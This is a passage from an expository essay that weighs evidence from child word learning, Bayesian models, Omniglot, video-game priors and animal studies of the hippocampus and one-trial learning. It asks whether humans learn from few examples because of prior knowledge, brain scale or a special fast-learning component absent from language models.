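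By the study's scoring, 47% of the children had a correct meaning for the word. But 35% of a control group who had never heard it also scored as correct, probably because olive looked odd among the other colours. With so few children, the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and the score rose to 63%, which still fell just short of statistical significance.

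The other tests showed partial learning. Of the eight children who understood the question about colours, four said after one exposure that "chromium" was a colour and that "tearval", a nonsense word, was not. Some children learned that olive had its own name but couldn't remember it, and two took "chromium" to mean green. By the end of the study, eight of the 19 children had learned nothing and one had learned the word completely.

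Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children learned something about a new word from a single exposure. They called this quick, partial learning fast mapping, and thought that children fill in the rest slowly over later encounters. The psychologist Daniel Swingley finds the result less impressive, because fewer than one in ten of the children seem to have linked the word to olive green.

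Carey and Bartlett also cite a dissertation by Mabel Rice on children who lacked the relevant background. Rice found 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" and 52 to learn "green". Telling the two apart was much harder. Four children still couldn't do it after 1,000 trials over several weeks, and the rest needed 430 on average. In the chromium study, by contrast, children who knew four or fewer colour words learned as well as those who knew nine or more. Apparently a child has to know that words can name colours before she can learn a colour word quickly, but knowing many colour words adds little. The two studies aren't fully comparable, since Rice required reliable answers while Carey and Bartlett gave credit for partial knowledge, and a three-year-old with no colour words may be unusual in other ways. Still,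 needing hundreds of trials to learn one distinction is much closer to how a neural network learns than to how children are usually thought to learn.

### How long children remember a new word

To learn a new word, a child has to work out what it refers to and then remember it. Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested these two steps separately in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*. They showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, and asked for "the roke". The children chose the unfamiliar object 69% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They could do this by elimination because they already knew the names of the other two objects.

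After a five-minute break, each child saw three objects that had been equally unfamiliar before the session, and the researchers asked for one they had named earlier. The children now did no better than chance. They did remember the first four names of the session if an adult had named the object directly.

Earlier studies had found that children as young as 13 months could remember a new word for a day. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) attributes part of the difference to the tests. Most of these studies asked the child to find the newly named object among familiar ones, so a child who was drawn to the newest object would have seemed to remember its name. The paper also describes an experiment by Haley Vlach and Catherine Sandhofer that controlled for novelty. About 70% of three-year-olds knew a new word immediately after learning it, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after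 a month. When the adult shook the object, repeated its name and had the child say it, just over 60% still knew the word after a month.

Experience with the object helps too. In *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, Kucker and Samuelson (2010) let two-year-olds play with the unfamiliar objects for a minute or two before naming one. Of the 13 who then picked the right object, 10 could still find it by name after five minutes. Other children heard the new words beforehand instead, and only 6 of 18 remembered, the rate expected from guessing. The children in the first group might have reached for a favourite toy, so Kucker and Samuelson repeated the experiment with toys the children had not chosen as favourites. This time 10 of 14 remembered. The groups were small, but the results fit Frank's suggestion that a child who already knows an object only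 has to attach a word to it.

When a two-year-old picks out the roke but forgets its name five minutes later, the learning is quite similar to a language model's in-context learning, which also doesn't last. This kind of fast mapping is therefore poor evidence that the brain has a component language models lack. Older children can remember the word for weeks if they get some help, which is better evidence. Supporters of the component view could also argue that two-year-olds forget because their memory systems are immature. Studies of word learning in people with amnesia test the role of memory more directly.

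### Word learning as Bayesian inference

One example of a new word leaves many possible meanings, even when a child sees exactly which object the speaker means. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals or spotted things. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposes that people weigh these possibilities by Bayes' rule.

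To calculate how likely the examples are under each meaning, Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word applies to. If a word applies to K things, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/K, and the chance of picking a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | meaning) = 1/Kⁿ

Under the size principle, a meaning that covers fewer things makes each of them more probable as an example, and this advantage multiplies with every example.

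Suppose that "fep" has only three possible meanings. There are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals in the learner's world, and she expects new words to name ordinary categories such as dogs, so she gives the three meanings prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. After one Dalmatian, prior times likelihood is

- Dalmatians: 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005
- dogs: 0.80 × 1/100 = 0.008
- animals: 0.15 × 1/1,000 = 0.00015

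Dividing each number by their total, 0.01315, gives the probabilities in the fourth column of the table. For three Dalmatians, the calculation uses 1/10³, 1/100³ and 1/1,000³.

| Meaning | Members | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 5% | 38% | 98% |
| Dogs | 100 | 80% | 61% | 2% |
| Animals | 1,000 | 15% | 1% | under 0.001% |

With one example, "dogs" is still more probable than "Dalmatians" because of its high prior. Each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by ten, so by the third example "Dalmatians" is much more probable. The extra examples fit all three meanings, but if "fep" meant dogs, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three dogs in a row to be Dalmatians. If the three examples were instead a Dalmatian, a terrier and a poodle, "Dalmatians" would be impossible and "dogs" would have a probability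 above 99.9%.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested 22 students at MIT and Stanford to see whether people reason this way. The students saw one or three photographs of things with a made-up name, then chose other things with the same name from 24 more photographs. The photographs showed animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the averages below cover all three categories.

| Examples | Others of the same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Others of the same ordinary kind (dogs) | Others of the same broad kind (animals) |
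|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Three of one ordinary kind | 94% | 91% | 4% |
| Three of one broad kind | 94% | 91% | 87% |

The fall from 76% to 16% is the predicted narrowing. Xu and Tenenbaum gave three- and four-year-olds a similar task with toys, in which a puppet who spoke another language wanted all of its "blicks". They report that the children's choices also fit the Bayesian account.

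Other psychologists questioned whether the narrowing comes from statistical reasoning. John Spencer and colleagues found in 2011 that the narrowing happened only when people saw the three examples at the same time. That would suggest people were comparing the pictures and noticing how alike they were. But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) ran a much larger online experiment and found the narrowing whether people saw the examples together or one after another.

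Prior knowledge is essential to this account. Suppose a learner considered every possible set of animals an equally plausible meaning for a new word. After hearing the word used for three Dalmatians, her best hypothesis would be that it means only those three dogs, because no smaller set contains them. She would never apply the word to a fourth dog. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that a learner can generalise only if she starts out giving almost no probability to most logically possible meanings.

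They leave open how she comes to do so, saying that the priors "may be innate or acquired". For their own model, each student rated the similarity of 403 pairs of pictures, and a program used these ratings to group the pictures into a tree of categories, which served as the possible word meanings. So the model shows how a person could use a set of categories to learn a word from three examples, but the categories came from adults who had spent some twenty years learning about dogs, peppers and trucks. Xu and Tenenbaum also don't claim that the brain multiplies probabilities. Their theory describes what people conclude from examples and why that is reasonable, and a neural network could in principle reach the same conclusions by other means.

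### Learning a handwritten character from one example

In the dog experiment, people already knew the categories and only had to learn which one a word named. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum wanted to see how people learn a new category. For their 2015 paper *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, they assembled Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character online, and the researchers recorded the pen movements as well as the finished image.

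In their main test, a person sees one unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong on 4.5% of trials. A standard image-recognition network trained on 30 other alphabets was wrong on 13.5%, and a network designed to judge whether two images show the same character was wrong on 8%. The researchers' own program, Bayesian program learning (BPL), was trained on the same 30 alphabets and was wrong on 3.3%.

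BPL represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. To make up a new character, it goes through these steps:

1. It chooses a number of strokes and builds each one from a library of small pen movements.
2. It decides how the strokes connect, for example whether one begins at the end of another or partway along it.
3. It carries out the instructions with slight random changes, since nobody writes a letter the same way twice.
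4. It turns the path of the pen into an image.

To recognise a character, BPL works backwards from the image. It reduces the ink to thin lines, tries different ways a pen could have traced them and keeps the few most probable sets of drawing instructions. Then it checks how well the instructions for one image could have produced another. It can also rerun the instructions to draw new examples. Judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

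BPL learned a good deal from the 30 alphabets, including which movements are common and how much handwriting varies. But Lake and his colleagues had already built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of smaller movements and that strokes join up in certain ways. BPL's error rate rose to between 11% and 14% when the researchers disabled either what it had learned about how characters vary or its ability to build a character from several parts. The built-in structure also made BPL less dependent on training data. With only five training alphabets, its error rate was still about 4%, while the standard network's rose to about 23%.

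Neural networks have since caught up on the recognition test. In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5%, lower than people's, for a network that alternates between two images to compare them and has no information about pens or strokes. Networks like this train on thousands of small comparison problems, so they learn how characters differ in general before they are tested on a new one. In a 2019 review of progress on Omniglot, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum objected that many of the best published results came from an easier version of the test, which mixes characters from different alphabets and gives the networks more characters to train on. They also pointed out that people can use one example to draw a character, divide it into parts and invent others in the same style, and that no single network could do all of this as well.

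So a network needs some knowledge of characters to recognise a new one after seeing it once, but it can get that knowledge from extensive practice instead of a built-in theory of drawing. The people in the experiment had practised too, since they were adults who had been reading and writing for years.

### Hiding what people know about a video game

A better test of the prior-knowledge view is to make people's knowledge useless and see how much worse they do. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tried this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They made a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and collects a key to reach a princess. Then they changed only the graphics, so the same moves would still win.

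In some versions, plain coloured squares replaced the pictures, so players couldn't tell a key from an enemy by looking. In others, the empty background looked full of objects, or two ladders no longer looked alike. People took less than 2 minutes on average to finish the ordinary game, but more than 20 minutes when the researchers masked all of these cues together.

Players lost less time when they couldn't tell what each object was than when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects. They also did much worse when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The most useful knowledge was therefore very general, and had little to do with specific objects such as keys or princesses. People expect the world to contain distinct objects worth investigating, and they expect similar-looking things to behave similarly.

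Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards. In an early comparison, people took about twice as long after the graphics changed, while the program did about equally well on both versions. The program had no expectations about ladders or spikes that the new graphics could violate. Without that prior knowledge, it also learned very slowly. The researchers say such a program needs about 4 million actions, or 37 hours of continuous play, to learn a simple game of this kind.

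Twenty minutes is still about a hundredth of 37 hours, so masking the graphics did not bring people down to the program's level. But even in the fully masked version, players knew that they were controlling something, that games have goals and that a wall would probably stay where it was. We can't tell from this experiment whether the rest of their advantage came from this knowledge or from a better way of learning.

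### A program with human-like assumptions

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, again including Tenenbaum, gave knowledge to a machine instead of taking it away from people. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* describes their agent, EMPA, which played 90 Atari-style games. It learned new games in minutes of play, about as fast as people did. Deep reinforcement-learning networks needed far more experience and failed to learn many of the games.

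EMPA starts with the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various types, that objects of the same type follow the same rules, and that important events happen when objects touch, such as one destroying, pushing or picking up another. It also assumes that the game is won or lost when certain conditions are met. As it plays, it uses Bayesian inference to find the combination of rules that best explains what has happened so far. If it hasn't yet learned what happens when it touches a certain type of object, it touches one. Then it plans by simulating possible moves with the rules it has inferred.

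With this much built in, EMPA has little left to learn about each game. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it doesn't have to find the objects itself. The rules it can consider are written in the same description language that the researchers used to write the games, so they always include the correct ones, which isn't guaranteed for a child.

In an online discussion that included Byrnes, one participant objected that EMPA is not a deep-learning system, so we can't learn anything from its success about why deep learning needs so much data. Another replied that we can, because ordinary learning methods matched people when given good priors, and people performed unimpressively without their usual priors. That participant took both results to suggest that human learning works much like algorithms we already know.

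The second argument is right that prior knowledge can greatly affect how much experience a learner needs. But EMPA uses its knowledge differently from a language-model-like system. It considers explicit rules, designs experiments to choose between them and plans ahead. If the brain does the same, a supporter of the component view could reasonably count this as an extra mechanism. To find out whether EMPA's prior knowledge is enough by itself, someone would have to give equivalent knowledge to an ordinary network. Researchers have trained networks to behave as if they had particular Bayesian priors, and some game-playing networks now learn from about two hours of play, but neither result settles how people learn from so few examples.

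### Where the knowledge comes from

Without their usual cues, Dubey's players still learned much faster than a standard network, as the scale and component views predict. But they learned at less than a tenth of their usual speed, which neither view would predict. Similarly, children in Rice's study who knew no colour words seemed unable to learn one quickly. These results are the best evidence so far that most of what looks like fast learning in adults, and perhaps in three-year-olds, depends on earlier knowledge.

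That knowledge could be inborn or learned. The two-year-olds in Kucker and Samuelson's study learned about the toys in the laboratory, and people have to learn how ladders work in video games. The expectation that the world contains objects is more likely to be inborn. But adults have had decades to learn it, so experiments on adults can't show whether it is inborn.

Lake's work shows how much the argument has changed. BPL fitted a view in which people learn quickly because they combine symbols, such as strokes and rules, into programs. Ten years later, Lake co-led the paper in which Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks can acquire similar biases through pretraining or meta-learning. In their example, someone says only that "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One learner might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because the numbers continue in order. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", which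 shares more characters with the original. If a network can learn the first learner's bias towards counting from its training data, it doesn't need a component for counting.

In the same discussion, Byrnes argued that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain how people learn from so few examples. He accepted that a teenager's thirty hours of driving lessons build on years of other experience, but said that no known algorithm could use that experience as well. Nobody can take a general learning program, let it explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of eighteen years, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. He thinks that if anyone could, companies would have done so instead of spending years on specialised systems.

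The author he was answering thought that the missing ideas would not be very exotic and that existing hardware was a large part of the problem. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns games from relatively little play, could drive as well as a person after roughly two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving would be about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons.

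## Animal studies of one-trial learning and brain size

In animals, researchers can destroy one brain structure and test whether the animal still learns quickly. They can't do this to people, though they can keep a person from using what she knows about ladders and keys. Animal studies can also block one chemical signal, record from a single cell during learning, or compare species whose brains differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

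Much of this research concerns memory for single events, which a neural network can't easily store at once without damaging what it already knows.

### Why storing one event can damage older knowledge

A network might have three inputs and one output. Each input is on (1) or off (0), and the output is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the pattern (1,1,0) gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which we'll assume is the right answer.

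Now the network has to learn that (0,1,1) should give 0. At present it gives 0.5. To correct this in a single step, the training program divides the error between the two weights that the pattern uses and lowers each by 0.25:

(0.5, 0.5, 0) → (0.5, 0.25, −0.25)

The new pattern now gives 0, as it should. But (1,1,0) gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 instead of 1. The network has partly forgotten the old answer because both patterns use the middle weight. For any two patterns of this kind,

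change in old answer = correction to new answer × (inputs the patterns share ÷ inputs the new pattern uses)

which here is −0.5 × 1/2 = −0.25. Large networks have the same problem. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* describes how networks that learn several tasks one after another often overwrite the weights for the earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

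Retraining on the old pattern repairs the damage. If the program corrects its weights on (1,1,0) and then (0,1,1) again, its answer for the old pattern rises to about 0.94. After more rounds, the weights settle near (0.67, 0.33, −0.33), which give the correct answer for both patterns. But this requires repetition and access to the old examples.

Separate codes avoid the damage altogether. Suppose an earlier stage turns the old pattern into (1,0) and the new one into (0,1), and the weights are (1, 0.5). Correcting the new answer takes one step, which changes the weights to (1, 0) and leaves the old answer at 1. But a network with completely separate codes can't generalise. The overlap that causes interference also lets a network that has learned about robins make a sensible guess about canaries.

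### Complementary learning systems

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals use both kinds of code, in different parts of the brain. Their theory works like this:

1. An event produces a pattern of activity in the neocortex, where similar things activate overlapping groups of cells.
2. The hippocampus turns this pattern into a code that uses few cells and overlaps little with its codes for other events.
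3. The connections between those cells change strongly at once, so a single exposure is enough to store the event.
4. Later, a part of the event, such as a smell, reactivates the whole code, and the hippocampus reinstates the original pattern in the neocortex.
5. The hippocampus also replays events during rest and sleep. Each replay changes the neocortex's connections slightly, and replays of different events alternate with one another.
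6. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

A much smaller fraction of cells is active at once in the hippocampus than in the neocortex. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, cite mathematical analyses showing that this reduces the overlap between the sets of cells that different events activate. Two events that each activate a random half of the cells share half of their active cells, while two that each activate a random 1% share only about 1%.

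The argument for slow learning in the neocortex came from simulations. McClelland and colleagues found that a network learns what a set of things have in common only if it learns about each one gradually, in alternation with the others. In one simulation, they took a network already trained on several birds and fish and taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to make mistakes about the other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin with the other animals, but it forgot very little.

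Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, gave replay a larger role, arguing that the brain can replay some events more often than others, depending on the animal's goals. An animal that has escaped from a predator once could replay the escape many times, and its neocortex would learn from it as if it were a common event. Kumaran and colleagues also argued that the hippocampus can generalise to some extent when one memory activates another. If an animal has seen A with B and, on another day, B with C, recalling B can connect A with C.

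By this account, a language-model-like system learns roughly as the neocortex does and has no fast store, although a language model's prompt can hold recent examples temporarily. The theory therefore supports the component view of how people remember single events, but it is less informative about how they learn a rule from a few examples. Replay increases what is learned from each experience, but repeating text soon stops helping language models, so repetition alone is unlikely to make up for a shortage of data.

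### When new facts fit old knowledge

The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues taught rats where to dig for food in a small arena. Each of six flavours was buried in a different place, and a rat that tasted one in the start box had to go to where more of it was buried. The rats took several weeks to learn the six pairs of flavours and places. The researchers then introduced two new flavours in new places, for one trial each, and a day later the rats remembered both.

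Two days after that trial, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the new pairs but couldn't learn further ones. Memories of this kind usually take weeks to become independent of the hippocampus. When the researchers operated only three hours after the trial, the rats forgot the new pairs. In an arena where the flavours kept changing places, rats didn't learn new pairs in one trial.

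The three-input network suggests why prior knowledge helps. The damage to old answers is proportional to the correction, and a new fact that fits what the network has already learned needs only a small correction. If the right answer for (0,1,1) had been 0.5, the network would have produced it without changing any weight. McClelland tested this idea in 2013 by returning to the simulation with birds and fish. The network quickly learned about a new animal that resembled those it had already learned about, with little damage to its earlier learning, while the penguin again caused interference. Kumaran and colleagues included this in the updated theory.

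These results support the prior-knowledge view, because the same brain learned a pair in one trial or failed to, depending on what it already knew. But the rats still needed a hippocampus for the first hours. Prior knowledge shortened the time they needed this fast store but did not replace it.

### Rats without a hippocampus

Bast, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *From Rapid Place Learning to Behavioral Performance*, trained rats to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool two metres wide. They moved the platform to a new place each day. A rat had to search for it on the first trial but could swim straight back on the second, ten seconds to 20 minutes later. On some second trials, the researchers kept the platform out of reach for a minute and measured where the rat searched. They compared eight zones, so a rat swimming at random would spend 12.5% of its time in the correct one. Before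 surgery, 89 rats averaged 28.5%.

The researchers then destroyed almost the entire hippocampus in 14 rats. In three other groups they left about 40% of it intact, at one end, at the other end or in the middle. A control group had surgery that did not damage the hippocampus. All 89 rats then had 40 trials over five days with the platform in one place, and 72 went on to a test with the platform in a new place.

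| Hippocampus remaining | After one trial | After 40 trials in the same place | After one trial in a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Searched the right area | Searched the right area | Searched the right area |
| About 40%, in the middle | Searched the right area | Searched the right area | Searched the right area, but less than intact rats |
| About 40%, at one end | Little or no preference | Searched the right area | No better than chance |
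| Almost none | No preference | Searched the right area | Worse than chance |

Rats with almost no hippocampus could still learn a place, but only by repetition. On the last test they did worse than chance because they kept searching where the platform had been for the previous five days.

This is what the component view predicts. The groups with 40% remaining are a further problem for the scale view. They had all lost about the same amount of tissue, so if only the amount mattered, they should have done equally well. But the rats that kept the middle did much better than the others.

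Bast and colleagues recorded from cells at one end of the hippocampus in rats that had lost the rest. The cells still fired in specific places, and in the one rat tested in a new environment, they quickly formed new patterns. Yet rats with only this end did badly in the pool. The researchers concluded that such rats can learn a location quickly but can't act on it, because only the middle of the hippocampus connects well both to detailed spatial information and to the areas that control behaviour. Similarly, an engineer who added a fast memory to a predictive network would have to make sure the rest of the network could use it.

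The hippocampus also speeds up learning that takes days. Kim and Frank (2009), in *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task*, rewarded rats for visiting the arms of a W-shaped track in the order right, centre, left, centre. Four control rats learned this within a few days. Three of the six rats with damage to the hippocampus had still not learned to alternate sides after ten days. They ran well on a straight track, so they could still run and still wanted food. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a fast memory can help an animal learn a rule as well as remember a place.

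Fish and reptiles also have a version of the hippocampus. Murray, Wise and Graham (2017) trace it to the earliest vertebrates, more than 520 million years ago, in *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective*. Damage to this structure makes goldfish, turtles and lizards worse at finding their way. Murray and colleagues conclude that the monkey hippocampus specialises in whole visual scenes. Macaques with damage only to the hippocampus do normally on several standard tests of spatial memory in which they reach for objects on a tray. But when they have to walk back to the flower pot that covered food, they do badly after two minutes, while intact monkeys usually manage after 20 to 30 minutes.

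A structure this old may help explain why animals, including people, can remember an event that a language-model-like system would have to see many times, but it can't by itself explain why people need only a few examples to learn things that a goldfish never learns.

### How a hippocampal cell changes in one step

Many hippocampal cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place, known as the cell's place field. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) studied how these fields form and move, building on a discovery some of them had reported in 2017. In the earlier experiments, mice ran laps on a treadmill while the researchers recorded from inside cells that had been silent until then. Sometimes a cell produced a plateau potential, an electrical surge in its branches that lasts much longer than an ordinary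 nerve impulse. On later laps, the cell fired as the mouse approached the place where the surge had occurred. Natural surges occurred on an average of only 1.4 laps while the field was forming, whereas the researchers triggered surges on about five laps when they injected current.

The researchers called this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. It differs from Hebbian plasticity, which neuroscientists had long considered the standard learning rule. In Hebbian plasticity, a connection grows stronger if its input is repeatedly active just before the receiving cell fires, within tens of milliseconds, and experimenters usually need dozens of repetitions. Under the new rule, inputs grow stronger if they were active several seconds before or after the surge, even if the cell wasn't firing at the time. In slices of brain tissue, five pairings of an input with a simultaneous surge roughly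 tripled the connection's strength.

Milstein and colleagues triggered surges in cells that already had a place field. In most cases, the field moved towards the place of the new surge. Inputs active near that place became stronger, and those active in the old field became weaker. Whether a connection strengthened or weakened depended on how strong it already was. A simplified version of the rule is

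new weight = old weight + r × (target − old weight)

where the target is high for inputs active close to the surge and low for those active a few seconds away from it. If r were 0.8, a single surge would take a connection 80% of the way to its target. If r were 0.001, closer to the small steps of a language model's training, it would take almost 700 repetitions to get halfway.

*The calcitron*, a modelling paper, describes the rule in its simplest form as supervised one-shot learning. A signal from outside the cell, apparently from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, determines when the cell learns. The cell then strengthens the inputs active at that moment and weakens the others. So the rule doesn't require calculating how much each connection contributed to a prediction error, which the training program does for every weight in a language model.

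A rule like this can also overwrite what a cell stored earlier, so it needs separate codes to be useful as a memory. Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity*, showed in simulations that the rule can store patterns in one shot and recall them from their content, even when connection strengths aren't finely graded. Their model also makes the traces of similar memories more distinct, as human memory does. *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning* reports that the rule applies to non-spatial information as well as places.

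A sudden change in a cell doesn't mean that the animal has learned from one example. In the experiments in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent cells acquired place fields in a single lap, but the animals had run more than 20 laps on average before this happened. It is also unclear how the changes last. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* notes that earlier studies found place-cell activity to be noisy from day to day, with few cells keeping the same fields.

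In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern points out that none of the biologically plausible learning rules proposed since 1949 performs better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating weight changes in artificial networks. The hippocampal rule is good at recording a single event, while backpropagation is good at finding patterns across many events, so the hippocampal rule doesn't contradict his claim. A brain that uses both kinds of rule could still need many examples to learn grammar.

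### Fast learning outside the hippocampus

Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, put a loose piece of tape on the floor of an arena, sticky side up. Mice walked up to it, sniffed it and got stuck. At least a day later, the researchers put the mice back in the arena with a new piece of tape in a different place. The proportion that touched the tape within 15 seconds fell from 71% to 29%. By a combined measure of their behaviour, 63% of the mice now avoided the tape, as did 58% of those whose first contact had lasted less than five seconds. Other groups of mice still avoided it after a month. Mice that had encountered tape without glue behaved the same both times.

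These figures leave out about a quarter of the mice, which avoided the tape from their first approach, so the researchers could not measure their learning.

The learning depended on the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. A few nerve impulses can strengthen a connection there through endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Longer repetition works through a different chemical pathway. When the researchers disrupted the endocannabinoid pathway, the mice learned less well. Of the 11 mice whose connections grew stronger, 10 had touched the tape for 20 seconds or less. Some mice that touched it for longer also learned to avoid it, but their connections did not grow stronger, so they must have used another mechanism.

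These results support the idea that brains have learning rules that don't depend on small repeated steps. But different regions seem to change quickly in different ways, which makes it less likely that a single special component accounts for all one-trial learning.

### Quick learning in small brains

Rats that fall ill after trying a new food often avoid its taste from then on. In 1967, James Smith and David Roll let rats drink sweetened water once and later made them ill with X-rays. The rats then avoided the sweet taste, even when several hours had passed between the drink and the X-rays.

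Animals learn some associations more easily than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill learned to avoid the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that got an electric shock instead learned to avoid the light and noise but not the flavour. Which cues animals learn to avoid also depends on the species. In 1971, Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues made rats and quail ill after they drank water that was both sour and blue. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail, which find their food by sight, avoided blue water even more strongly than sour. In 2003, John Ratcliffe and colleagues found that vampire bats didn't learn a taste aversion, although related bats with a more varied diet did. Vampire bats live on blood and have little need to tell safe foods from poisonous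 ones.

These are some of the clearest cases of inherited prior knowledge. A sick rat strongly favours taste as the cause of its illness, so it doesn't have to consider every sight and sound of the past few hours and may need only one example.

Insects can learn in one trial too. A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. After getting sugar with a smell just once, a bee will often stick out its tongue at the smell alone, and some bees still do so a day later. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, of which some 2,000 on each side of the brain store associations with smells. Each smell activates only a small fraction of these. In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues disabled the inhibition that keeps the rest inactive, so that more cells responded to each smell. The flies could still learn to tell very different smells apart, but not similar ones. Flies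 therefore seem to keep memories from being confused by using a few, mostly different cells for each one, much as the hippocampus does, although their brains evolved separately.

If quick learning required an enormous network, these animals shouldn't be able to do it. But a defender of the scale view can reply that linking a smell with sugar is much easier than what people learn from few examples, and bees do need more practice to learn something abstract. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to choose whichever pattern matched the one they had just seen. The bees needed about 60 trials, but could then apply the rule to new patterns and transfer it between colours and smells. These studies rule out the scale view for simple associations, but leave open whether larger brains need fewer examples to learn a new rule.

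Experiments on learning sets test this more directly. In 1949, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of problems, each with two new objects, one of which always had food under it. A monkey can only guess on the first trial, but after that it has enough information to choose correctly every time. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn each problem, but after about 250 problems they chose correctly on about 97% of second trials. They had learned to learn from one example, as neural networks can through meta-learning.

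Rats and cats improved much less in similar experiments, and for some years psychologists thought that a species' score reflected the size or complexity of its brain. But most of the tests required animals to tell objects apart by sight, which suits monkeys. When Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz used smells in 1974, rats formed learning sets quickly. An animal may therefore score poorly because it has trouble telling the objects apart, even if it could learn the rule quickly using another sense.

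### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. She finds that larger rodent brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size as brains get larger, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about ten times as much. By her estimate, a rodent brain with the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, as expected for a primate brain with that many neurons. She therefore describes it as a "remarkable, yet not extraordinary" scaled-up primate brain.

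Neuron counts also explain some apparent exceptions to the idea that animals with bigger brains are more intelligent. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which mainly helps coordinate movement. Its cortex has fewer than six billion, compared with 16 billion in ours. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern mentions ravens and parrots, which have small brains but sometimes behave almost as intelligently as chimpanzees. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that these birds' neurons are packed so tightly that some of the birds have as many in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains. Long-finned pilot whales are harder to explain, because by one estimate they have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as people.

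Herculano-Houzel's work is good evidence that humans evolved a larger brain without a new kind of brain tissue, but it doesn't measure how many examples a larger brain needs to learn something. The human cortex has two or three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. If connections increase in proportion to neurons and the Chinchilla formula applies to brains, which is a lot to assume, a compute-optimal network three times larger would need only about 2.3 times less data to reach the same error. That difference is far too small to explain why a child learns a language and a chimpanzee doesn't, unless some abilities appear suddenly once a brain is large enough.

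Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that evolution increased the total amount of information the human brain can process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think this change in degree can look like a difference in kind, because an animal can't use a rule that needs more memory than it has.

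Suppose an animal sees a row of coloured lights and has to judge whether the second half mirrors the first. It must remember two colours for a row of four, such as red, green, green, red, and four colours for a row of eight. An animal that can remember only two colours will judge the short rows correctly, but the long ones will look random to it, and it may never discover that one rule covers them all. An animal with slightly more memory could learn the rule and apply it to rows it has never seen.

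In an earlier related experiment, published in 2020, Cantlon and Piantadosi worked with Stephen Ferrigno and Samuel Cheyette to teach children, adults from the United States and adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia to touch brackets in order on a screen. Most of them spontaneously arranged new brackets in nested pairs, as in "( [ ] )". Rhesus monkeys did this too, but only after more exposure. This fits a difference in degree between the species, and few other comparisons show one species needing more examples than another to learn the same structure.

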